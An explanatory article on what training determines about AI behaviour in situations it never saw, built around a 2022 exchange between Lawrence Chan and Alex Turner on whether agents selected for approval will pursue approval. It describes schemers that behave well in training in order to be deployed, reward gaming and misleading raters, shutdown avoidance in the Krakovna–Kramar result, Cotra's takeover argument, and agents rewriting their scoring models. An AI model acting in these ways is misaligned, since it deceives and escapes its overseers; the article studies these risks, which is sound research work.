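# Out-of-distribution behaviour: what training does and does not select for in situations it never contains

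## The two criteria and the exchange they come from

Out-of-distribution behaviour is what a machine-learning system does in situations that its training did not contain, or contained too rarely to shape its behaviour. Developers train AI systems on a limited set of situations, and the systems meet others after release. How far good behaviour in training predicts good behaviour afterwards is an old problem in machine learning. It matters especially in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Researchers in that field disagree about how far training determines what a system will do in new situations.

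An exchange of comments from December 2022 sums up the disagreement. Lawrence Chan, a machine-learning researcher at UC Berkeley, had published a post called "Shard Theory in Nine Theses" on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. (LessWrong's *Shard Theory* page dates it to 19 December.) Shard theory, a research programme started by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, treats a trained agent's values as a collection of "shards", which are influences on decisions, shaped by past rewards and activated by particular contexts. Chan liked much of this, but he doubted the thesis that it is a mistake to think of trained agents as maximising reward.

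Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments. He pointed out that developers do not want an AI that games its reward, and that a system with enough foresight might avoid situations that would hook it on its own reward signal, much as he has avoided cocaine all his life. Chan replied with a principle he considered fairly uncontroversial, that if you select agents hard enough for doing well at X, you should end up with agents that care about things like X. For example, if you select agents for human approval, you should expect them to maximise it, even where what the humans approve of differs from what they would want if they were fully informed.

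Turner did want to make this controversial. Training, he replied, selects for conformity with every function that would have given the same feedback in the past, and human approval is only the one that comes most easily to mind. Why not say that the agents were selected for "human approval until next year, but extremely high approval on OOD cheese-making situations"? ("OOD" is short for out-of-distribution.)

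Chan expected an agent that had learned to please its human judges to go on pleasing them in new circumstances, by misleading them if that worked. Turner proposed an alternative scoring rule that matches human approval throughout training but gives an enormous score to making cheese when the chance arises later. An agent that followed this rule would behave exactly like Chan's agent until then. Turner used cheese as an arbitrary example, not a forecast, to object to inferring "will pursue approval" from "selected for approval". The same reasoning would support the cheese prediction, because the record of feedback fits both. He anticipated the reply that his rule is more complicated and called it reasonable, but he thought that anyone who gives it has started to reason about how learning works inside the network, and should continue to do so.

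Chan and Turner disagreed less than this suggests. Chan had added that selection need not produce an agent that cares about exactly X for its own sake, and he called reward-gaming quite likely but nowhere near inevitable. Turner agreed that the possibility deserved attention, but less than it had received. They differed on how much one can conclude from the fact of selection alone.

A *selection criterion* is a function that scores behaviour and that training is said to select for. *Plain approval* is the criterion "what human raters approve of", applied the same way in every situation. A *split criterion* agrees with plain approval in every training situation but differs from it in some others, as Turner's does. A *selection argument* is the inference from "agents were selected for X" to "the resulting agents will pursue X, or something like it".

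### How training shapes a policy

Suppose a company wants an assistant that tells good jokes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes the usual training process. Developers first pretrain a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, mostly by having it predict missing or upcoming pieces of a large body of data. They then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters judge the assistant's jokes, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the score used to train the assistant.

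The assistant's *policy* is the rule, held in the network's weights, that maps each situation to an action or to a distribution over actions. If a user asks for a joke about accountants, the assistant might produce a pun with probability 0.3 and an anecdote with probability 0.7. The *reward* is the number the scoring process gives to the assistant's action. *Reinforcement learning* uses these numbers to change the policy so that well-scored actions become more likely, and *gradient descent* makes the change. It calculates the direction in which to adjust each weight to improve the result, then moves all the weights slightly in those directions.

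In its simplest form, the update after the assistant takes action a in situation s and the scorer returns reward R is

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to that action in that situation, and α for the size of the step. The symbol ∇ marks the direction in weight-space that raises the probability fastest. If the raters like the pun, R is positive and the probability of a pun rises slightly from 0.3, whereas a negative R lowers it. Methods used in practice typically compare R with an estimate of how well the policy would have done anyway, so that a mediocre joke doesn't become more likely just because its reward is positive.

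The *training distribution* is the set of situations that the system is trained on, together with how often each occurs. Here it might include many requests for office jokes, a fair number for jokes about cats and a handful for jokes about tax law. A situation is *out of distribution* if it is absent from training or too rare there to have shaped behaviour. If the company later connects its joke-teller to the controls of a dairy, the assistant is clearly out of distribution. Most real cases are less obvious. A joke request in a language that the raters never saw may or may not count, depending on what the network learned from the languages they did see.

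The update rule contains terms only for what the assistant did, not for what it would have done at the dairy. Training still changes the dairy behaviour, because the same weights produce it, but no rater ever scores it.

### What "selected for" means when there is one network

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argued that a system trained by reinforcement learning does not necessarily want reward, even though textbooks define reinforcement learning as learning to act so as to maximise a reward signal. Some months after that paper, the exchange with Chan took place. Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) restated Turner's point with dogs. People picture a trainer who gives a dog a biscuit for sitting, and a dog that sits in order to get biscuits. Ringer instead describes asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the rest. Over time this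 produces dogs that sit on command, though no dog ever had a biscuit. Similarly, the policy in basic reinforcement learning does not take reward as an input. The reward is used afterwards to calculate changes to the weights.

The comparison with breeding corrects one mistake but can suggest another, that training chooses among rival networks. A breeder starts with animals that already vary, then keeps some and discards others without knowing what makes a dog sit. Gradient descent usually works on a single network and computes which changes to it would have made the good actions more likely. This raises the question of what it means to say that training "selected for" something.

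Alex Mallen's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes selection as acting on *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside the network that influence its actions, sometimes only in certain contexts. Training selects a pattern when the pattern gains influence, meaning that it affects the probabilities of actions more strongly or in more contexts. In the joking assistant, one pattern might raise the chance of a pun whenever a cat comes up. If raters like the cat puns, the updates strengthen that pattern at the expense of others in the same set of weights.

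*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the word differently, for language models in particular. It proposes that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Training would then select a whole character, including its habits, so a rater who rewards a dry joke may be strengthening a character who is dry in general.

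The word can also mean either that a model *would score well* or that training *is likely to reach* it. This distinction came up in the comments on Ringer's post. Ringer had written that reinforcement learning obviously exerts selection pressure towards a model that optimises for something highly correlated with the overseer's reward. One reader replied that this was not obvious, because such a model might earn a very high reward while all the models near it in weight-space earn little, in which case small steps would never reach it. Ringer accepted the distinction. He had meant that such a model would score well, and he regarded it as an open question whether training is likely to reach it. Much of the argument between Chan and Turner is about how often the first claim can be used in place of the second.

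Philosophers of biology draw a related distinction between the trait a process selects for and the traits that merely accompany it. *From Toys to Games* describes a toy that the philosopher Elliott Sober used to explain it, in which balls of various sizes and colours drop through platforms whose holes get narrower towards the base. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, only green balls reach the bottom, even though the toy sorts them by size. Jerry Fodor argued that when traits are linked, there is no fact about which one selection was *for*. Sober replied that this would make even careful biological experiments futile, and concluded that one of Fodor's premises must be false.

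Sober seems to have the stronger argument, and his causal sense of "selection for" fits the jokes well. The raters' liking caused the rewards and cheese caused none of them, so it is fair to say that training selected for approval and not for cheese. But this describes only the history of the feedback. It leaves open which rule the finished network follows, just as the balls at the bottom of the toy are green whatever property the holes sorted for.

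### Three ways behaviour can change in a new situation

When the company puts its assistant in charge of the dairy, the assistant may break down, sending the vats meaningless commands or text unrelated to running them. Ngo and colleagues call this capability misgeneralisation, and it is how software ordinarily fails in conditions it wasn't designed for.

The assistant may instead stay competent but work towards the wrong goal. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations despite correct feedback in training. Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In one of them, recounted by Ngo and colleagues, an agent was rewarded for opening boxes and needed one key per box. In training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was a good policy.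 When the experimenters provided more keys than boxes, the agent still collected keys efficiently, even though most of them were now useless.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) adds a test that distinguishes these two outcomes. A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the model has the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. If an assistant could not run a dairy well under any instructions, for example, then running one badly is not goal misgeneralisation.

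The remedies differ too. Ngo and colleagues imagine a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that rates those results. Better predictions should reduce breakdowns. But if the rating part is systematically off, better predictions can make matters worse, because the system then plans more skilfully towards the wrong goal.

The remaining possibility is that the system acts differently *because* it has noticed that its situation has changed. The key-collecting agent went wrong without any notion of training or testing. Ngo and colleagues instead describe a system that has a long-term goal of its own and knows enough about its circumstances to see that high scores make its developers more likely to trust and deploy it, and less likely to alter that goal. It behaves well for those reasons until good behaviour no longer serves the goal. They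 call this deceptive alignment, and many writers now call such a system a *schemer*.

A schemer has to be able to tell when training has ended and real use has begun. In a small test, Ngo and colleagues asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, whether given news articles could have been part of its pretraining data, and it classified them all correctly. They say this shows only that the model could recognise text from outside its pretraining, which falls short of recognising the move from training to real use.

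The split criterion describes an agent that remains capable but uses its capabilities for something else. The cheese half resembles the key-collecting case, since the agent may have liked cheese all along and never had an occasion to show it. The "until next year" half needs an agent that keeps track of the date and switches. That agent need not be deceiving anyone, since its rule may just include a date. It is a schemer if it tells good jokes this year *in order to* be in charge of a dairy next year. Raters who see only this year's jokes would give all of these agents the same marks. Mallen's follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, gives this as the reason for caring about motives, since agents that behave almost identically in training can behave radically differently in deployment, depending on what drove their behaviour in training.

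### Where the views part

There are three competing views about what follows for trained models. Chan holds that strong selection for approval gives good reason to expect agents that pursue approval or something close to it. Turner holds that we can predict very little from a selection argument until someone supplies the mechanism by which training would produce the agent in question. On the third view, represented by Mallen's model, selection narrows the options to policies that score well, and the choice among them depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it settle on one of the many policies that fit its training equally well.

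They disagree about whether a network's built-in biases already rule out a rule as contrived as the split criterion, what trained language models do in situations outside their training, and whether developers can select for behaviour they have never observed.

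## Why the same feedback fits both criteria

If plain approval and a split criterion give the same score to everything the joke-telling assistant does in training, then training on either one produces the same network. This follows from the update rule in a few lines of algebra. Chan, Turner and Mallen can all accept it, but they disagree about what to expect from the network at the dairy. A commenter who shared Chan's expectations conceded in the 2022 thread that gradient descent cannot distinguish how far an agent carries a trait beyond its training.

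### What the update leaves out

Take the simplest case, in which each training episode consists of one request s and one response a. Write d(s) for the share of training that consists of situation s, and R(s, a) for the reward. The assistant's average reward in training is

J(θ) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a | s) R(s, a)

Training needs to know how J changes when the weights θ change. In this formula the weights affect only π, because neither the mix of requests nor the raters' taste in jokes depends on them. Differentiating gives

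∇J(θ) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a R(s, a) ∇π(a | s)

Nobody can compute this sum directly, since it runs over every possible response. But the gradient of log π is ∇π divided by π, so π ∇ log π can replace ∇π:

∇J(θ) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a | s) · R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s)

This is now an average over the requests the assistant receives and the responses it gives. The trainer can draw a request, let the assistant respond, and use R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) as an estimate of this average. Multiplying the estimate by a step size α gives the update rule stated earlier.

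The factor d(s) multiplies every reward in the formula. If the dairy never comes up, d(dairy) is zero and the reward for making cheese there drops out, whether it is 0, 1,000 or minus a million. A real run uses even fewer rewards than the formula includes, because it samples only a few of the possible responses to each request. The score of a joke that the assistant never tried therefore has no effect either.

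Suppose two companies train the same assistant from the same initial weights and with the same random seed, the number that fixes every chance event in a run, including the order of the requests and the draw of each response. One company scores responses by plain approval and the other by Turner's criterion. Both runs begin with the same request, and they produce the same response because the weights and the draw are the same. That response gets the same score in both runs because the criteria agree about it, so the first update gives both networks the same new weights. The same reasoning applies to every later episode. The companies therefore finish with identical networks, which will do the same thing at a dairy, whatever that is.

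The usual refinements don't change this. If the trainer compares each reward with an estimate of how well the policy would have done anyway, that estimate comes from the same past rewards in both runs. If a learned reward model replaces the raters, the same ratings produce the same reward model in both runs. That model can score a dairy transcript no rater has seen, and the score will shape the policy if such a transcript appears in training. But then the dairy is part of training, and a criterion fits the feedback only if it matches that score.

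In longer tasks, the assistant's actions partly determine which situations it meets, so d changes as it learns. The two runs still match at every step, but only the situations they visit count as training situations, and these may be far fewer than the environment offers. If an agent never enters a side room, for example, training leaves the reward in that room undetermined.

The result concerns the same run under two scoring rules. Different runs on plain approval alone may well produce different networks. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes, in general terms, two settings of the weights that both do well in training but behave differently in the test. Which one the developer gets depends on inductive biases and on random effects such as the initial weights. So networks with the same training record can behave differently at the dairy, but replacing one criterion with the other does not cause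 the difference.

### One run, two descriptions

"Selected for plain approval" and "selected for the split criterion" thus describe the same training run. Researchers can easily confuse which criterion describes the run with which policy the run reaches, and some have done so in print.

Alignment researchers often distinguish outer alignment, whether the scoring function rewards what people want, from inner alignment, whether the trained system pursues what the scoring function rewards. John Wentworth argued in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020) that if the optimiser works perfectly, every failure to carry good behaviour from training into deployment is an outer alignment failure. He defined the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected reward over the training distribution, so if that policy misbehaves after deployment, the objective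 must have given the highest score to a bad policy. He applied this argument even to a system that deliberately behaves well only until its developers deploy it.

One critic replied that no training environment matches the real world exactly, so on this view practically every problem in deployment would count as outer misalignment. Evan Hubinger, whose definition Wentworth had used, said he had meant the expectation to cover all data, not only the training data. Another commenter applied the narrower reading to a small grid world whose training maps contain no lava. The reward function gives +100 for stepping into lava, and the policy walks into lava whenever it can. If only the training distribution matters, the reward function counts as outer aligned and the policy as inner aligned, which the commenter thought seemed bad.

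The lava reward is a split criterion with lava in place of cheese, and it illustrates the dispute. Plain approval and the split criterion give every policy the same average score over the training distribution, so selection cannot distinguish them. Their averages over all possible situations differ, but a claim that training selected for plain approval in this wider sense goes beyond the information the updates used. Wentworth later restated his argument in the other side's terms, saying that outer alignment, full optimisation and no generalisation error together give an aligned system. This seems a better way to put it, because it makes generalisation a separate condition, the one that a perfect training score does not establish.

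### How much training leaves open

Suppose users will put the assistant in ten situations that training never contained, and in each one it can do one of two things. If its behaviour in training is fixed and it always does the same thing in the same situation, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible policies, all with the same training record. If people would approve of exactly one action in each new situation, one of these policies gets everything right, ten make a single mistake, and 252 get exactly half right. With twenty new situations, there are over a million policies.

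These numbers measure what the feedback leaves open, not how likely training is to produce each policy. Gradient descent does not choose among policies with equal probability. The same weights produce the assistant's jokes in English and in French, so training on one usually affects the other. If all 1,024 policies were equally likely, we would expect trained networks to get about half of such choices wrong. Image classifiers and language models often do much better than that on inputs they have not seen, so something besides the feedback must be narrowing the options.

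One might hope that a large enough training run would leave few situations out. Rare situations make this difficult. Suppose the dairy comes up once in a million episodes, in training and in use alike, and the company trains on 100,000 episodes. The chance that the dairy never appears is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

After release the assistant handles 100 million episodes, and the company should expect about 100 of them to involve a dairy. Training for ten times as long, on a million episodes, would still leave a 37% chance of never including a dairy, and reducing that chance to 5% would take about three million episodes. Even then, dairies would probably contribute only a few updates among millions, which may be too few to shape what the assistant does there.

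The dairy is not the only rare situation. If there are a thousand kinds, each as rare as the dairy and independent of the others, a run of 100,000 episodes will miss about 905 of them. Over 100 million episodes of use, the assistant will encounter the missing kinds about 90,500 times. That is less than 0.1% of its work, so its average performance could look excellent even though the company has no direct evidence about any of those cases.

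### Why "extremely high" and "until next year" matter

Two details in Turner's wording don't affect the updates. As long as no cheese-making occurs in training, the score for cheese doesn't change the weights. The details matter for an agent that has the split criterion as its goal and plans how to satisfy it.

Suppose an ordinary good joke earns 1, successful cheese-making earns 1,000, and a failed attempt at cheese-making earns nothing. The agent can either tell the joke or try to get to a dairy. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, it is worth 1,000p on average, so it beats the joke when p is greater than 1 in 1,000. An agent with this goal would drop its ordinary work for a very slim chance of making cheese. It might steer conversations towards milk, or ask the raters whether they know any dairy farmers. The raters would mark this down, and the updates would weaken whatever produced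 it.

A large bonus therefore makes the odd goal easier to detect. If cheese were worth only 1.5, an attempt would have to succeed more than two-thirds of the time to be worthwhile, and the agent might never try during training. At 1,000, the agent's training record can match an approval-seeker's only if the agent sees almost no chance of getting the cheese.

The same feedback fits both criteria because of the date clause. If the clause means that cheese counts only from next year, cheese obtained this year earns nothing extra, so the agent should tell jokes during training rather than waste effort trying to get cheese directly. A planner that looks further ahead might still spend effort this year on improving its chances next year. If some trick during training would raise those chances by more than 1 in 1,000, it is worth trying by the same calculation. But for an assistant that its developers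 have not yet released, the most promising preparation may be to tell very good jokes, as a schemer would.

Turner's example therefore makes a claim about feedback and a stronger one about agents. The feedback fits the split criterion however large the bonus is. An agent that pursues the criterion intelligently will behave the same way in training only if further conditions hold, and the date clause helps to meet them. The example needs neither clause if the policy merely has a habit of making cheese in dairies, because such a policy would not go looking for a dairy.

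### Goals that fit the same training

Researchers have stated the problem formally in several ways, and the differences affect what one can conclude. The most compact version comes from work on CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. If the coin always lies at the right-hand end in training, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earn the same rewards. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, define goal misgeneralisation with two lines. Let R be the true reward, R′ another reward function, E the training environments and E′ the new ones, and let π^R stand for a policy that maximises R. The agent's policy π misgeneralises if, for some R′,

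on E: π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R

on E′: π ≈ π^R′, but π^R is different

The agent acts like an R′-maximiser everywhere, but this looks like maximising R only in training. The intended agent also looks like it maximises R in training, so applying the definition requires observing the agent in the new environments.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* has a statistical version. It compares two explanations of an agent's observed path τ, that the agent was pursuing some reward function or that it was following an unoptimised rule. If the agent scores badly in the new setting and the first explanation gives its paths the higher probability, its goal has misgeneralised. An observer can then estimate which goal it was pursuing, with

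probability of R after seeing τ ∝ probability of τ if the goal is R × prior probability of R

The same formula shows why watching the agent in training can't distinguish between two goals that predict the same paths there. The first factor is the same for both goals, so it cancels when we compare them. Whether an observer starts at a thousand to one in favour of plain approval over the cheese rule or at even odds, a million good jokes will leave those odds unchanged, so any preference for plain approval has to come from the prior.

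The ≈ signs in the first definition also matter, because training usually stops at a good score rather than a perfect one, so a rival goal need not match the feedback exactly. In one experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent earned a point for each apple it collected and lost one when a monster hit it, and it could pick up shields for protection. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, with monsters nearly always present. When the researchers let it play for 200 steps, it often destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The training feedback was enough to distinguish the two goals, since the agent ate some apples and never earned anything for shields themselves, but a preference for shields had worked well enough. Identical feedback, as in Turner's criterion, is the limiting case of this more common problem.

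Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, divide the possible states of the world into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward in each visited state. In CoinRun, the set includes both rewards for the coin and rewards for the end of the level. Because membership depends on behaviour, a goal can belong to the set without matching the training rewards exactly. For example, doubling every reward would leave the best actions unchanged.

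To predict behaviour in a new situation from the set of compatible goals, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks it uniformly at random from the set. They then imagine a new state in which the agent can shut down or carry on. If it shuts down, it reaches a state where it receives a reward only once, while carrying on may lead to states it can return to repeatedly. For any goal that favours shutdown, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a repeatable state produces a goal that favours carrying on, provided the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. With n repeatable states there are n such swaps, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% when n is 9.

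The proof also requires that rewards are never negative and that the agent cannot return from the new state to any training state. But the result depends mostly on the random choice of goal, which Krakovna and Kramar list among the assumptions they would like others to relax. The figure could be very different for a learner that favours some compatible goals over others.

They also argue that one can rearrange the rewards of unvisited states freely and stay within the set, because these rewards do not change what the agent received in training. That is true, but if expected reward includes later rewards, a huge reward in an unvisited state can make it worthwhile for the agent to leave the familiar states and go there. Its training behaviour would then no longer be optimal, and the altered goal would fall outside the set. This is the same problem as with the 1-in-1,000 chance. The rearrangement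 is safe if the agent cannot get from training states to the unvisited ones, or if the rewards along the way offset the gain from going there.

### What ratings can reveal about a reward function

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make that condition explicit in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They study systems that infer a reward function from data, as the joke company does when it trains a model to predict its raters' judgements. A reward function is *partially identifiable* if the data narrow down the candidates without singling one out. Reward functions that would generate the same data belong to the same group, and no amount of that data can tell them apart.

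Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data show how an optimal agent behaves, the reward can take effectively any value in states that agent never visits. The rewards for leaving the visited states may have to compensate, so that leaving does not become the better choice. For example, a criterion could assign a reward of 1,000 to cheese and still fit the demonstrations if it also assigned a reward of −1,000 to the journey to the dairy.

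Raters who compare two stretches of behaviour and say which is better supply richer data. Skalse and colleagues assume that these raters make mistakes more often when the two are close in value, and that there are infinitely many comparisons. Even then, the data leave the reward function undetermined in two ways. First, it can add points when the agent enters a state and subtract them when the agent leaves, which is harmless because it never changes which policy is best. Second, it can assign any value to unreachable transitions, which are those that no possible course of events from a starting state includes.

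"Unreachable" is a much stronger condition than "unvisited". A dairy that turns up once in a million episodes is reachable, so with unlimited comparisons the raters would eventually judge some cheese. The theorem therefore understates what a real, finite set of ratings leaves open. By contrast, situations that carry next year's date are unreachable if the training environment contains none, and more ratings of the same kind will not help.

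Skalse and colleagues point out that this ambiguity is harmless if all the candidates lead to the same outcome. They find that this is true for most kinds of data when the developer computes the best policy for the same environment. There is no such guarantee when the system moves to an environment with very different reachable states. What the system has learned about reward then depends mostly on the inductive bias of its learning algorithm.

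A smaller change can cause trouble too. Suppose opening a valve produces cheddar half the time and brie the other half. One reward function gives 1 point for either cheese. Another gives nothing for cheddar and 2 points for brie. Both make opening the valve worth 1 on average, so a learner that watches an expert operate it cannot tell them apart. At a second dairy, the same valve produces cheddar nine times in ten. Opening it is still worth 1 by the first function but only 0.2 by the second. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version, in which the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever actions have different effects in the new environment. Their proof covers data that depend only on the average value of each action, and it requires rewards that can vary with the outcome. Asking raters to compare a batch of cheddar with a batch of brie would distinguish the two reward functions.

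A reward model can also be very accurate on average and still strongly reward a policy for the wrong behaviour. For example, it might match the raters everywhere except at the dairy, where it gives 1,000 for cheese that they would score at 0. If dairies make up one in a million training cases, its average error is 0.001, compared with a typical score of 1 for a joke. Now suppose a policy is optimised against this model in a setting where one in ten attempts to reach a dairy succeeds. Each attempt gets an average reward of 100 from the model, but would get 0 from the raters. Optimisation therefore makes the policy seek out dairies, and the average error is no longer small because dairies are no longer rare.

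### Goodman's "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman found the same problem in all reasoning from past cases to new ones. David Hume had asked in the eighteenth century what entitles us to expect the future to resemble the past. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman argued that the future will resemble the past in only some respects, and asked how we know which regularities to extend. He called this the new riddle of induction.

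Goodman's example was an invented colour word, *grue*. For some future time t, an object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before t, or if it is blue and nobody does. An object doesn't have to change colour at t to be grue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and because people examined it before t, it is also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But the two hypotheses lead to different predictions about an emerald first dug up after t, which should be blue under the first and green under the second.

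Plain approval corresponds to green, the split criterion to grue, and the end of the year to t. The jokes rated so far correspond to the emeralds already examined. Rating more jokes before the year ends would support both hypotheses equally, just as examining another thousand green emeralds before t would.

Goodman argued that we cannot dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a time and the definition of "green" does not, since this depends on which words a speaker starts with. Let *bleen* apply to blue things observed before t and to green things not observed before t. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention t to define "green", as grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise. Goodman concluded that the form of a hypothesis and its fit with the evidence could not separate the regularities we may extend from those we may not. His own answer relied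 on past use, because people have made many predictions with "green" and hardly any with "grue".

Others have answered that green is simpler, much as Turner expected people to say that his criterion was too complicated. Goodman's imaginary speaker shows that a rule can be simple in one vocabulary and complicated in another. For the joke-telling assistant, simplicity depends on which distinctions its network learns easily, which is partly an empirical question. Unlike an undiscovered emerald, the assistant can also be tested in any dairy its developers simulate. Its weights determine what it would do there once training ends, but the developers can't work out what that is from either description of the training run.

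## The case that agents selected for approval will pursue approval

Chan expects agents to pursue approval because of what happens as training gets broader. In a narrow task, many things go along with reward. For example, if the raters happen to love puns and photocopiers, an assistant that tells only office jokes can earn top marks by putting a photocopier pun in every joke. Puns are then a *stand-in* for approval, something that accompanies it in training but is not the same thing.

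Chan starts from the fact that reinforcement learning favours policies that earn more reward on the training distribution. As developers train a system on more kinds of task, fewer proxies for reward stay perfectly correlated with it. Once a proxy diverges from reward, updates weaken policies that pursue the proxy because they earn less than policies that pursue reward. Chan therefore expects training to favour strategies that directly optimise a representation of reward, such as an internal estimate of what will score well.

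Suppose a thousand proxies for approval match it perfectly on office jokes, and each has an independent 90% chance of still matching it each time the company adds another kind of task, such as eulogies or tax advice. After 50 additions, about five of the thousand would still match, since 0.9⁵⁰ is roughly 0.005.

Chan took much of this intuition from distributionally robust optimisation, a family of methods for training models that do well on every group in their data, not just on average. An image classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass, for instance, may learn to look for grass. Chan noted that rebalancing the data and retraining is generally enough to remove many such correlations.

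Chan didn't regard the argument as exact. He borrowed a comparison from Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, which likens treating reward as the agent's target to Newtonian mechanics, and Turner's view of reward as a chisel that shapes the network's thinking to general relativity. Chan thinks that predicting a trained agent will pursue reward is, like Newton's laws, accurate enough for most purposes, although he says the approximation breaks down in several important ways. In the thread with Turner, he said that selection for X is a reason to consider the hypothesis that the agent will game X, and that he thought such behaviour quite likely but not inevitable.

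He also made an exception for deceptive alignment. Adding tasks won't expose a schemer, whatever its long-term goal, if the schemer recognises the tasks as training and can do them well.

### When raters make mistakes

Human raters make it more likely that rewarded behaviour will differ from good behaviour. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra considered a company that trains one powerful network on many different difficult tasks, from software development to novel-writing, using reinforcement learning on human feedback and other measures of performance. She argued that such training favours systems that do whatever is rewarded, even when the developers wanted something else.

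If raters prefer confident tax advice to advice that admits doubt, for example, an honest assistant loses points whenever the law is unclear, while one that predicts the raters' reactions can avoid the loss. In a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Lukas Finnveden similarly wrote that an AI trained on human feedback might almost always do slightly better by reasoning about which action will get the highest rating. Byrnes replied that this holds only if other things are equal. Regularisation, a common addition to training that penalises some settings of the weights, could favour a different policy even if it earned slightly less reward.

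Cotra argues that a system that wants high ratings could secure them by taking control of whatever produces them. In the essay's *Appendices*, she expects this training approach to lead eventually to an AI takeover, even if developers test for unintended behaviour and change the training to remove it. She thinks a takeover is avoidable, but probably only if developers become worried enough to switch to another strategy.

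One critic objected that raters' mistakes bring only some human values into conflict with reward. The assistant may get a lower rating for being honest about tax law when the rater is mistaken, but an aversion to harming people or overpowering its raters would rarely lower its ratings. If the assistant acquired such an aversion from human writing, training on the ratings would do little to remove it. This objection seems right to me. Raters' mistakes explain why training might weaken honesty, but a takeover also requires the loss of other restraints.

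### What to expect from a new starting point

A more modest version of the view is that an agent will probably pursue some plausible extrapolation of its reward. This version makes no claim about what the agent wants. The commenter who conceded that gradient descent cannot distinguish between traits by how far they carry beyond training based this conclusion on how trained systems have behaved. Agents rewarded for their score in an Atari game usually go on scoring fairly well from new starting positions, and image classifiers recognise photographs that were not in their training data. In CoinRun, "get to the right-hand end" is one plausible extrapolation of the reward, and it still earns the reward in any new level that has the coin at the right.

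Turner accepted much of this. He agreed that a trained network would tend to earn more reward in deployment than a randomly initialised one, but he called that a weak, correlational prediction. He estimated about a 2–5% chance that agents would end up basing their decisions *primarily* on something very close to reward, and about a 60% chance that they would give reward at least some weight for its own sake, as he believes people do.

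The Atari evidence supports predictions about small changes. A new starting position uses the same rules, controls and scoring as the old ones, whereas the dairy may have very little in common with a request for a joke. Doing better than a random network is also a low standard, which an assistant could meet through its ordinary work alone.

### Reward in an episode that nobody scores

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, made a more definite prediction, which Turner quoted in the thread. Christiano expected a reinforcement-learning agent to maximise reward *conditioned on the episode appearing in training*, because gradient descent would select for that. He added the condition in reply to Richard Ngo, who had suggested that an agent that wanted reward would try to persuade people to put its episodes into the training data. Christiano answered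 that if such efforts reduced the agent's reward at all, the updates would make them less likely, since updates come only from episodes that appear in training.

Read literally, the condition doesn't specify what the agent does in an episode that will never be used for training. Christiano suggested several ways to fill this gap. When developers train on random samples of deployment, as they often do, every conversation has a natural reward, which is the reward it would earn if it were sampled. When they don't sample, the agent could extend the idea of reward in other ways, but he thought nearly all of them led to the agent seizing power to secure its reward. If the agent instead did something that humans would score badly, they would probably train on those episodes and correct it.

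Ngo thought the extensions differed more than this. An agent that wants the highest *proportion* of available reward might rewrite its training to last a single step, collect a perfect score and stop. One that wants to impress the model that scores it might rewrite that model to give everything high marks. Neither agent has an obvious reason to keep accumulating power, though Ngo didn't consider either outcome likely. He also imagined credibly telling an agent that its episode will enter training only if it misbehaves badly. An agent that follows Christiano's condition exactly would then misbehave just badly enough for the episode to be included, which Ngo found very counterintuitive.

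Turner asked what the reward would be if an AI copied itself to another server and the original lab then blew up. Christiano agreed that such cases are ambiguous, but maintained that typical deployment episodes are not. His answer works better for next month's office jokes than for the roughly 100 dairy episodes that the company expects among 100 million. If the company trains on a random 1% of deployment, it will draw one dairy episode on average, with a 37% chance of drawing none.

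### Rewards the agent never finds

Turner objected that agents often fail to maximise reward even in training, which they should do if training selects for reward maximisers. Agents trained on video games die in them and miss shortcuts that experts use. He imagined a glitch in StarCraft, a strategy game, that would give DeepMind's program AlphaStar a million points of reward for a sequence of 300 precise actions. If the program chose each action at random from only ten options, a single attempt would succeed with probability 10⁻³⁰⁰. Until an attempt succeeded, no training update would make the program more likely to use the glitch, regardless of the size of the reward.

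Longer training may not solve this. As the program settles on strategies that already win, it becomes less likely to try anything else. If its chance of finding the glitch halves after every game, the chance that it ever finds the glitch is at most twice the chance in the first game, however many games it plays.

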